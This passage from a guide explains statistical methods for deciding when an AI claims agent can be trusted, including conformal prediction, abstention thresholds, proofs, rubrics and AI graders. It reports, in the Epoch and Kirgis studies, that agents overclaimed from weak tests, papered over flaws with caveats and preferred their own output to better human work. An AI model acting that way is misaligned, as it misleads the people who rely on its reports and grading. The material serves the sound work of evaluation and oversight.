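With 2,000 files and three groups (all claims, water damage and large claims), coverage for large claims lies between 90% and 92%. With only 199 files, the upper limit would be above 100%. The lower limit would still hold, but the method might meet it by producing enormous ranges.

*Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found that, in simulations with four overlapping groups, this method and a new one both had accurate coverage in each group, while ordinary split conformal prediction was less accurate.

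The same calculation protects against shifts that the insurer can describe in advance. A shift in the mix of claims gives some claims more weight than they had in the calibration set, and coverage still holds if the insurer includes those weights in its formula. With the three groups above, coverage already holds in a year with three times as many large claims. To prepare for older customers, the insurer could add a term that rises with the customer's age. As before, the relation between a claim's features and its cost must stay the same.

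These guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets, like the original 90%. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, studies coverage for the calibration set actually drawn, using the simpler fit that leaves out the new claim. With high probability, the shortfall in every group is at most proportional to

√(α(1 − α) × d × log n / (n × share of cases in the group))

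where d is the number of terms in the formula for the margin. Halving the shortfall therefore takes roughly four times as many files. Duchi proves that no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

This seems to conflict with simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, in which the simpler fit fell clearly short of the target when the number of terms reached 5% to 10% of the number of calibration cases. Both results can be right, because Duchi's describes how fast the shortfall shrinks and leaves out constant factors that matter in small samples. An insurer with thousands of files and three groups could use either method. With 200 files and 15 groups, it should include the new claim in the fit.

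*Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) expresses the trade-off through a cap, K, on the extra weight a guarantee can give any one case. A higher cap allows guarantees for smaller groups. The paper cites an earlier bound in which the possible deviation from the target is K × d / (n + 1), so protecting groups half as large with the same possible deviation takes twice as many files.

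The user therefore has to choose the groups and weights, and the guarantee covers only those. Gibbs and colleagues also allow much richer formulas, in which the margin can vary with every feature, but these need a penalty to stop the formula from fitting every file. The penalty reduces coverage somewhat, and the method estimates by how much at each point.

Gibbs and colleagues tested their method on violent crime rates in American communities, using 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. They required exact coverage when weighting communities by the share of residents in each of four racial groups, and let the margin vary with features such as age and income. Split conformal prediction reached the 90% target overall but missed it under the racial weightings, while their method met it under all of them. The coverage estimates also showed that their method's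 ranges covered too few of the older communities and too many of the high-income ones. A user who cares about age could add it to the weightings that require exact coverage. Gibbs and colleagues think small adjustments like this are usually acceptable, but warn against repeating them until the formula fits the quirks of one dataset.

### From numbers to text

A language model's answer is free text rather than a number or an item on a short list. If a customer asks why the insurer reduced a payment, thousands of different letters would be acceptable, so the system can't return every one that scores well enough.

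One solution is to build the set from the model's own attempts. In *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), Quach and colleagues draw answers from a model one after another, discard poor or repetitive ones and stop according to a calibrated rule. The resulting set contains at least one acceptable answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This is useful when a staff member picks one of five draft letters, but not when an agent sends letters itself. The method also fails when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. If the model can't produce an acceptable answer to 12% of questions, the rate can't reach 90%, however many answers are drawn.

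The other solution makes a single answer less specific. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced it in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Suppose the agent writes summaries of claim files, and the insurer wants at least 90% of them to contain no false statements:

1. The insurer collects 199 summaries and splits each into separate statements.
2. A program gives each statement a confidence score, for example based on how often it recurs when the agent writes the summary again.
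3. Staff mark every statement true or false.
4. For each summary, the insurer records the highest confidence of any false statement. Removing everything up to that level would have removed all the errors.
5. It sorts these 199 numbers and takes the 180th smallest. Suppose this is 0.80.
6. In new summaries, it deletes every statement with a confidence of 0.80 or less.

The rank argument applies unchanged. In at least 90% of new summaries, the most confident false statement will be at or below the threshold, so no false statement survives. For the Ortega file, the result might be:

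| Statement | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A pipe burst in the kitchen | 0.98 | Kept |
| The policy covers burst pipes | 0.95 | Kept |
| The claim is for $26,000 | 0.93 | Kept |
| A plumber had repaired the pipe a year earlier | 0.62 | Deleted |
| The customer shut off the water within an hour | 0.55 | Deleted |

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on factual questions and mathematics problems. They reached correctness rates of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

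The guarantee covers false statements but not omissions. If the earlier repair did take place, deleting the mention of it could hide the fact that decides the claim. Deletion can also remove the support for a sentence that remains, such as the reasons for a conclusion. A statement counts as false only if the graders mark it false, so the kinds of error they overlook during calibration will also go undetected in use.

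Coverage can also differ between topics, as it does for numbers. A single threshold set on all summaries may be too lenient for medical reports and too strict for broken windows. *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (2024), by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, adapts their method for overlapping groups to this problem. It also lets the guarantee vary, so where 90% would require deleting nearly everything, the system can keep more of the text and attach a lower figure, such as 70%. This is more honest than returning an empty answer that contains no errors, but the reader has to notice the figure.

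### How failure shows

A conformal method can meet its coverage target and still be useless, so the insurer should always check the size of the sets as well as their coverage. If the average set contains 3.4 of the agent's four actions, the method rules out very little, even with 90% coverage. With text, the equivalent warning signs are vague or very short answers. A summary whose statements have all been deleted counts as a success because it contains no false ones. The insurer can track the share of statements deleted and ask staff how often a summary lacked something they needed.

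Narrow ranges can be a bad sign too. Covering a large claim takes a margin of thousands of dollars, while covering a small one takes a few hundred. If the insurer picks the method with the narrowest average range at 90% coverage, it will favor methods that miss too many large claims and reach 90% by covering more of the small ones.

The remedy is to measure coverage in named groups, using files that were not used in calibration. Suppose the ranges contain the true bill for only 30 of 40 new claims with handwritten invoices. If coverage in this group were 90%, ten or more misses would occur about 0.5% of the time. Unless this was the worst of many groups examined, the insurer should calibrate the group separately or add it to the formula. If coverage falls in every group at once, the more likely cause is a change in the claims or their costs since calibration. Unforeseen changes of that kind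 require methods that keep adjusting during use.

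## Deciding when the system should act and when it should decline

When the agent's prediction set for a claim is {pay, ask for documents}, someone still has to choose between the two. The agent can abstain and pass the claim to a person. The insurer's target allows for this because the 2% limit applies only to claims the agent decides.

The insurer first scores every new claim by how likely the agent is to handle it correctly. It then sets a threshold. The agent decides the claims that score at or above the threshold and abstains on the rest.

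A system with predictable errors can be more useful than one with fewer errors. Suppose 90 of the agent's 120 errors are again on the 200 complicated files. If it refers those files, its error rate on the files it decides falls from 6% to 1.7%. A rival agent gets only 4% of files wrong, but it is equally likely to err on any file, so its error rate stays at 4% however many it refers. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about AI at work. Organizations can plan around predictable failures, but unpredictable ones force them either to check everything or to accept a risk they don't understand.

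The score can come from several sources:

| Source of the score | What it might show for the Ortega claim | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated confidence | "95% sure" | Those the agent is sure about |
| Agreement among repeated runs | Nine runs out of ten pay | Those the agent repeats in every run |
| Distance to known cases | The nearest checked file is a $24,000 water-damage claim | Those on claims that look ordinary |
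| Described difficulty | A long file that requires detailed knowledge of policy wording | Those caused by something the description leaves out |

Researchers often compare scores by their AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen case the system got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen case it got wrong, counting ties as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

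### Asking the model and rerunning it

The simplest method is to ask the agent how confident it is, but its answers don't help if it gives nearly every file the same figure. Models also tend to be overconfident. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open models on eight datasets and found average confidence between 74% and 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident where they made the most errors.

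Confidence may not be the best thing to ask a model about. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate themselves in several ways, and for most models another rating separated failures from successes better than confidence did. Ratings of how much effort a question took added the most information when combined with confidence.

A model's confidence may also reveal little about that model in particular. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared models' confidence in their own answers with the average confidence of 20 models. If a model knew its own particular weaknesses, its confidence should predict its errors better than the average does. The paper found no sign of such knowledge, which suggests that stated confidence mostly reflects how hard a question looks to any model.

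Training can improve these reports. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained models either to state their confidence after answering or to flag uncertainty while still reasoning. The stated confidence was more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, while the flags appeared early enough to act on problems. The experiments covered factual questions, and the researchers note that agents using tools may need several kinds of flag.

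Agreement among sampled answers usually works better than the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. On seven of Kotte's eight datasets, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.82, while scores based on word probabilities had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.62. The exception was a task in which models filled in structured data fields, where a word-probability score reached 0.82 and agreement reached 0.73. Measuring agreement requires ten extra runs per case.

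### Comparing a case with known ones

Novelty detection scores a case by how far it lies from the system's earlier cases. *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors* (Lau and Biedermann, 2020) describes a judge who receives a computer's forecast that a convict will reoffend. The judge may know how accurate the program is overall but not how good this forecast is. Lau and Biedermann suggest that the judge also ask for the nearest neighbors, the most similar cases in the program's data, and compare them with the convict much as lawyers compare precedents. Judges and juries can understand this comparison without statistical training or access to the program's source code. Lau and Biedermann offer it as additional information, not as a complete test.

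The claims agent could do the same by showing staff the five checked files most like the Ortega claim, with its decision on each and whether it was right. If it was wrong on three of the five, staff should read the Ortega file themselves. If even the most similar files are very different from the Ortega claim, the agent's record provides little evidence about whether it will decide this one correctly.

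Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) proposes a voluntary tool called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before a doctor uses an AI device on a scan, the tool would compare the scan with the images the developer used to train and test the device. If the scan is an outlier, the doctor could avoid the device, seek a second check on its output, or use it with less confidence.

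The proposal's main advantage is its focus on the individual patient. Even if a developer's data include enough women over 70, a new patient in that group can have a scan unlike any of theirs. Scanners also differ in contrast and resolution, so a patient's image may be unusual only because of the machine. But developers have yet to build the proposed tool, so its benefits are unproven.

Any such tool depends on which features it compares and how it weights them. Suppose the insurer measures the distance between two claims as the difference in amount, in thousands of dollars, plus 1 if the type of damage differs. A $24,000 water-damage claim is then at a distance of 2 from the $26,000 Ortega claim, and a $26,000 fire claim is at a distance of 1, so the fire claim seems more similar. If the insurer measures amounts in tens of thousands instead, the distances become 0.2 and 1, and the water-damage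 claim seems more similar. This is another form of the reference class problem, but the insurer can at least test which version of the distance best predicts the agent's errors on its checked files.

An agent can also be right about unfamiliar cases. A claim for a stolen beehive may be unlike any earlier file and still be easy to decide, because the policy lists beehives and the customer has a receipt, while a claim that resembles 300 others may contain an altered invoice. Suppose the agent was wrong on 24 of the 200 most unusual files (12%) and on 96 of the other 1,800 (5.3%). It was wrong more often on the unusual files, but declining all 200 would avoid only a fifth of its errors, and it would have been right on 176 of the files it declined.

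### Rating what a task demands

Difficulty predicts error more directly than novelty does. Zhou and colleagues forecast a model's success on a question from what the question demands, which they rate on 18 scales. Each scale has a written rubric that runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each step up a scale is meant to cut the number of people who can meet the demand to about a tenth.

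The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model rates every test question on the 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that human raters had agreed on.
2. The model under test answers the questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of demand, using only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. The model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. For example, Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.
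4. A simple predictor learns from the ratings, and from how easy each answer is to guess, which questions the model gets right. It can then forecast success on a new question as soon as someone has rated it.

The predictor is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Training it for one model took four seconds on a laptop processor. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and to 15 models. They compared it with a language model that they had trained to forecast success from the question's text, and with a random forest that used only numerical summaries of the words. These are the average AUROCs, with more weight on the more accurate models:

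| Questions to forecast | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The forecast probabilities were also well calibrated, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. But an AUROC of 0.75 means that if you pair a question the model got right with one it got wrong, the one it got wrong has the higher score a quarter of the time. For o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the AUROC on new benchmarks was only 0.71. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their collection has too few hard questions to show where strong models fail.

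Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the paper's 2026 *Nature* version, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure may be an AUROC loosely described as accuracy. In the 2025 preprint, the AUROCs for these two models were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, but 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks.

Newer models need to be tested on harder scales. Microsoft reports that GPT-5, like o1, does better than ordinary models at logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, though performance still falls as tasks become more demanding. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a second set of rubrics for questions now rated 5 or higher.

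Other researchers have extended the approach in several directions:

- *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses it for agents. The researchers collected results on 5,230 tasks from agents built on 216 models, in order to predict how hard a task is from its description before any agent attempts it. Each agent tried each task only 1.2 times on average, so the data cannot show whether a particular agent succeeds consistently.
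- Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires. The result shows which kinds of work are promising for a trial. It does not test whether a system meets the demands of a single case, so it can't tell the insurer which claims to refer.
- Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add a model's tendencies, such as its attitude to risk or its readiness to answer questions beyond its knowledge.

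Tendencies need a different formula because a model can have too much of one as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ask whether a model would prefer $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. They therefore give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and model the chance of success as proportional to

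σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the strength of the tendency, a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Forecasts that combined tendencies with abilities were better than forecasts from either alone. However, the researchers wrote easy questions specifically to bring out the tendencies, which probably matter less on ordinary tasks.

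A description can always leave out what matters. *Beyond the high score* (2025) used demand ratings to predict how well AI agents cooperate in groups, but the predictions were poor for several of the entries. The researchers suspect that the ratings missed important factors. Similarly, an insurer could write rubrics for a file's length or number of overlapping policies, but a high rating for length would not reveal that a letter on page 40 withdraws the claim.

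### Setting the threshold

The choice of threshold depends partly on values. Lau and Biedermann distinguish evaluating the evidence from making a decision, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. An examiner may strongly believe that a fingerprint is the defendant's and still refuse to say so, because a false identification would do so much harm.

One approach is to refer a claim to staff when the expected cost of a wrong decision exceeds the cost of a review. If a review costs $40 and a wrong decision costs $2,000, the agent should refer any claim with more than a 2% chance of error. For a claim like Ortega's, where a mistake could cost $26,000, the limit would be about 0.15%. This works only if the forecasts are calibrated at such low probabilities, and the insurer would need many thousands of files to check that.

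The other approach starts from a target error rate. Conformal risk control chooses the threshold on a calibration set so that the error rate among accepted cases stays below the target with a stated confidence. (Split conformal prediction, by contrast, returns a set of answers for every case.) Suppose the insurer wants at most 2% errors with 95% confidence, and has 2,000 checked files that played no part in building the score:

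1. It lists possible thresholds in advance, from strict to loose.
2. At the strictest threshold, it counts the claims the agent would accept and the errors among them.
3. It calculates a 95% upper bound on the error rate, as it did for random samples of claims.
4. If the bound is 2% or less, it moves to the next threshold. At the first failure it stops, and it uses the last threshold that passed.

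| Lowest score accepted | Claims accepted | Errors | Error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.6% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 900 | 7 | 0.8% | 1.5% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 1,300 | 15 | 1.2% | 1.8% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 1,500 | 24 | 1.6% | 2.2% | Fail, so stop |

The agent will decide claims that score at least 0.85 and refer the other 35%. The measured error rate at a threshold of 0.80 was also below 2%, but 1,500 files are too few to rule out a true rate above 2%.

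The guarantee holds because the insurer tests the thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. If it tested 200 thresholds and picked any that passed, it might choose a bad one that had passed by luck. With a fixed order, it can end up with a bad threshold only if the first one on the list with a true error rate above 2% passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The insurer can therefore test as many thresholds as it likes without correcting for their number. The guarantee also holds if the error rate does not rise steadily as the threshold loosens.

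The drawback is that one early failure ends the scan, so the first threshold must accept enough claims to have a chance of passing. For a 2% limit, that means at least 149 claims, even if none was decided wrongly. The insurer may look at the scores when it chooses this threshold, but not at which decisions were wrong.

Written out, with a for the target and δ for the accepted risk of failure, the guarantee is

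Pr(true error rate among accepted cases > a) ≤ δ

The probability refers to the random draw of calibration files. These files must be drawn independently from the same stream as future claims, so a shift in the claims can invalidate the threshold. If no threshold passes, the agent does not decide any claims.

The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate across accepted cases. The 15 errors in the table could be ten among 1,250 routine claims (0.8%) and five among 50 storm damage claims (10%). The agent would still pass, even though a customer with storm damage faces five times the permitted error rate.

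The number of cases needed depends heavily on the type of bound. The insurer can use an exact bound because each decision is either right or wrong. Other outputs can be partly wrong, for instance when an agent extracts nine of ten names from a document. A common bound for such cases adds √(log(2/δ) / (2n)) to the measured error rate, where n is the number of accepted cases. With 1,300 accepted claims and δ at 5%, this adds 3.8 percentage points, so the insurer couldn't show an error rate below 2% even if it found no errors. That would take about 4,600 accepted claims without an error. Bounds that take account of how much the errors vary need fewer cases.

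### The least a system must decline

Before running the scan, the insurer can calculate the smallest share of claims the agent would have to decline. Let m be its error rate on all cases and a the target, and suppose each decision is either right or wrong. If the agent declines a share q of the cases, the best possible result is that every declined case would have been an error. The remaining errors are then m − q, out of the 1 − q cases it accepts. To meet the target, it needs

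(m − q) / (1 − q) ≤ a

which rearranges to

q ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a)

For the insurer, this is (0.06 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 4%. Of 2,000 files, the agent would decline 82, all of them errors, and make 38 errors on the other 1,918. This is possible only if the 82 lowest scores are all on files it would have got wrong. In the scan above, it declined 35%, partly because the score was imperfect and partly because the upper bound allows for chance. If the score were unrelated to errors, declining files would not lower the error rate.

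Kotte gives this formula and applies it to a model that extracts names from news stories. The model has an error rate of 24% and the target is 10%, so it must decline at least (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 15.6%, of the texts. A smaller model with an error rate of 42% must decline at least 35.6%. If outputs can be partly wrong and the worst possible error is M instead of 1, the denominator becomes M − a, where a is the target, and the minimum share of texts to decline rises.

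Kotte tested 716 configurations, each combining a model, a dataset, a score and an error target of 20% or lower. With the simplest bound, only 51 configurations (7%) had a threshold that passed. The best bound, which works like the gambler's bets in the stopping rule for tests, raised this to 80 (11%). None of those 80 exceeded its error target on the test data. Over five random divisions of the data, 1 of 409 passing configurations did.

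Most of the failures occurred because the models made too many errors to begin with. At a 10% target, they had to decline at least 58% of factual questions on average, according to the formula. They did not need to decline any requests to fill in data fields, where the error rate was only 3%. Combining scores did not help, since no combination passed where every individual score had failed. Reducing the model's error rate was more effective. The largest model Kotte tested has 72 billion parameters, and stronger current models would probably pass more often, but the formula applies to them too.

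The minimum can also be far below what is possible in practice. For the model with the 24% error rate, Kotte reports a passing threshold at a target of 25%, which is higher than the model's original error rate. The only scores available for this model came from word probabilities, which were barely better than guessing on that dataset.

### How declining goes wrong

No confidence threshold can filter out errors that the agent makes with high confidence. Suppose the agent consistently misreads a common policy clause, gets 3% of all claims wrong as a result, and gives those claims its highest confidence scores. They pass even the strictest threshold, so the error rate among accepted claims never falls below 3%. The insurer will notice this if the calibration files include such claims. To catch confident errors that appear later, staff should also check a random sample of the claims the agent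 accepts, since they would otherwise see only the ones it refers to them.

A referral also helps only if someone reads the file. At 100,000 claims a year, referring 35% gives staff 35,000 files to read. In the scan, the 700 declined files contained 105 of the agent's 120 errors. If staff read them all carefully and make no mistakes, only the 15 errors on accepted claims remain, or 0.75% of all files. If they have time to read only two thirds and approve the agent's suggestion on the rest, about 35 more errors remain and the overall rate is 2.5%. The insurer should therefore measure the combined error rate of the agent and staff, and work out how many referrals its staff can handle before it sets the threshold.

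Finally, the agent may decline far more often for some groups than for others. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 files come from customers writing in a second language. The agent declines 120 of these (60%) and 580 of the other 1,800 (32%). The overall guarantee still holds, but customers writing in a second language wait for a person about twice as often. A novelty score can have the same effect in a hospital, where patients unlike those in the training data would more often go without the device's help.

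The insurer should report the share of claims declined in each group alongside the error rate among accepted claims. Lowering the threshold for second-language customers would shorten their wait, but the agent would probably make more mistakes on their claims. The insurer also cannot yet give them a separate guarantee, because the agent accepted only 80 of their files and a 2% error limit requires at least 149. The insurer can check more of their claims, work on reducing the agent's errors on them, and assign enough staff to keep their wait short in the meantime.

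## Checking a decision on its own merits

Every error rate so far depends on staff who opened a file and worked out whether the agent was right. They can do the same for the Ortega claim without looking for similar cases. How much such a check can establish depends on the kind of decision. From strongest to weakest, the options are:

| Check | What a pass establishes | Decisions that admit it |
|---|---|---|
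| Proof or certificate | The answer satisfies a precise written statement | Mathematics, schedules, some software |
| Test or rehearsal | The output worked under the conditions tried | Code, database changes and other actions that a copy can reproduce |
| Hard rule | The decision does not break that rule | Anything with exact limits, such as payments |
| Expert judgment | A qualified person found the decision acceptable | Decisions whose facts and standards an expert can assess |
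| Model grader | Another model rated the decision acceptable | The same decisions, when there are too many for experts |

No one can prove that paying Ortega was right, but a rule can check the amount, a rehearsal can check the payment order, and a claims handler can judge the rest of the decision.

### Answers that carry their own proof

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A certifying algorithm returns its answer with a certificate, which is evidence a much simpler program can use to check the answer.

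Suppose the insurer must send inspectors to 40 damaged houses tomorrow. Each inspector can visit one house and is licensed for only some kinds of damage. If the scheduling program returns "possible", the certificate is the list of who goes where. The checker confirms that every house is on the list, no inspector appears twice and everyone has the right license. If the program returns "impossible", the certificate is a group of houses with too few qualified inspectors, such as seven houses with roof damage when only six inspectors have a roofing license. A theorem that Philip Hall proved in 1935 ensures that one of these two certificates always exists.

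The checker needs only a few lines of code, so the insurer can trust the schedule even if it came from a language model that has often been wrong. But the certificate is reliable only if the data is correct. If an inspector's license expired yesterday and the list still includes it, the checker will approve a schedule that breaks the rules.

In a computer-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. People can therefore trust a new result from an AI system even if it has no track record on similar problems. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). An OpenAI system proved a result in Yang–Mills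 theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei, and produced both a 1,147-page written proof and a Lean version.

The checker verifies the statement as written, so someone must still confirm that it is the right statement. This is easy for Fermat's theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. It is much harder for Yang–Mills theory, because the statement relies on formal definitions of a quantum field, and a mistake in one of them could make it a different theorem. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version, but the company had not yet released the written proof. With the Lean version, nobody has to read 1,147 pages to know that the conclusion follows from the definitions. Outside experts should still be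 able to read the definitions, since OpenAI chose the physicists who approved them.

A small mistake in a formal statement can make its proof worthless. Suppose the insurer wants proof that its payment software never pays more than a policy's limit. A programmer writes this as "the limit minus the amount paid is never below zero" and uses Lean's natural numbers, which have no negative values. Lean then evaluates 50,000 − 70,000 as 0, so it would accept the proof even for software that overpays by $20,000. The insurer should also have Lean list the assumptions behind a proof, because an author can add unproved ones.

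### Tests, rehearsals and hard rules

Most outputs allow only partial checks. If the agent writes a program that calculates depreciation, staff can run it on 50 items whose value they have worked out by hand. The program may pass all 50 and still fail on an item bought on February 29. It may also be correct but so badly organized that nobody can maintain it.

For an action, the equivalent of a test is a rehearsal:

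1. The insurer copies the part of its database that the action could affect.
2. It carries out the agent's command on the copy.
3. It lists every record that changed and compares the list with the records the action should affect.
4. It confirms that the real records have not changed since it made the copy, and then runs the command on them.

Suppose Ortega filed the same claim twice and the agent wants to close the duplicate. Its command selects claims by surname, and in the step 3 rehearsal on a copy of the data, it closes 41 of them. This reveals the error before it affects any customer. But the rehearsal covers only what the copy contains, so it can't show how Ortega will react to a letter. It also can't show whether closing the claim is right. If the claims were for separate floods, closing one would be a mistake even if the command worked perfectly.

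Hard rules work on any decision with exact limits. A payment must not exceed the policy's limit or the loss minus the deductible, the policy must have been in force on the day of the damage, and the insurer must not pay the same invoice twice. With a $500 deductible, any payment above $25,500 on Ortega's $26,000 claim is wrong, whatever reasons the agent gives. A payment of $25,500 passes this check, but it could still be wrong if the policy excludes this kind of leak.

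The rule-checking program should read the original documents or database, not the agent's summary of them. If the agent misreads the date of the damage and passes on the wrong date, the program will compare that date with the policy and find nothing wrong.

### Criteria written for one case

The remaining questions, such as whether the photographs fit the plumber's account, call for judgment. Judgment is more consistent when an expert first writes down what a good answer to this case must contain. HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI published in 2025, uses this approach. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria, most of them specific to one conversation. A model checks which criteria an answer meets, and each one met adds or subtracts up to ten points.

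A claims handler could write similar criteria for the Ortega file before seeing what the agent decided:

| Criterion | Points | Met by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Establishes that the pipe burst suddenly, because the policy excludes slow leaks | +10 | Yes |
| Compares the plumber's invoice with the photographs | +5 | No |
| Subtracts the $500 deductible | +5 | Yes |
| Pays for a better kitchen than the customer had before | −8 | Yes |

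The score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total, here (10 + 5 − 8) / 20, or 35%. Writing the criteria first keeps the handler from fitting them to the agent's answer, but the criteria may not cover an unexpected mistake. None of these four, for example, covers a payment to the wrong person. The insurer should make some criteria mandatory, because reading the invoice carefully does not make up for a serious error elsewhere.

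The research group Epoch AI applies this approach to its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) argues that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

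Epoch tested six models again in November, including newer ones from both companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

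The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An insurer that asked its agent to choose between the agent's decision letter and a handler's could therefore end up with the worse one. Removing the writers' names may not help, because a model may favor text that resembles its own.

### Experts who know the question

Expert reviewers can have preferences too, so the insurer should mix the agent's decisions with those of its staff, put them in the same format and hide who made each one. But sometimes the best-informed reviewers can't be blinded.

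Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, accepted that trade-off. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers so that an agent could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running costs, and access to the web and powerful processors. Researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agent's papers as they would for a leading conference, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

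The papers scored 2 and 1. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. In the project on distribution shift, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked and argued that no such signal existed. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". A rerun of that project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had most of the same problems.

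The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both points, and that some of their own group were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either and raised many of the same objections.

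Those AI reviews were milder, though, and usually gave a "weak reject". They listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting over. Kirgis and colleagues note that the results can't show whether the AI reviewers recognize good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. For the same reason, the insurer must test a grader on good decisions as well as bad ones.

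Blinding doesn't make experts agree, either. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. The insurer should therefore measure how often two handlers disagree when they independently mark the same sample of files.

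### What a grader's flags are worth

Experts can't read 100,000 claims a year, so the insurer may want a model to grade the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent gets 6% of its decisions wrong, and the grader catches 80% of the bad decisions but also flags 10% of the good ones. In 1,000 decisions:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Good decisions | 94 | 846 | 940 |
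| Total | 142 | 858 | 1,000 |

Only 48 of the 142 flags (about a third) are right, because bad decisions are rare, as pneumonia was at the first clinic in the X-ray example. The grader is still useful, because only 12 of the 858 decisions it passes (1.4%) are bad. That is below the insurer's 2% limit, provided staff read the 142 flagged files.

The same grader would give very different results on different kinds of claims. On routine claims, where 1.7% of decisions are wrong, only about one in eight of its flags would be right. On complicated claims, where 45% of decisions are wrong, almost nine in ten of its flags would be right, but 15% of the decisions it passed would still be wrong.

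This result depends on the grader catching 80% of bad decisions. If it caught only half, 3.4% of the decisions it passed would be bad. To keep that share below 2%, it has to catch at least 71%. The insurer can measure the catch rate on the 120 errors its staff found earlier. If the grader catches 96 of them, its true rate is probably between 72% and 87%, and the low end of that range is just above the required 71%.

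An AI grader may also be weakest where the agent is weakest. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the limits that AI judges share with AI workers as a reason to have people judge the work. In the center's own test, the Remote Labor Index, people compare each AI-made freelance project with a paid professional's version. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, the automated grader agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

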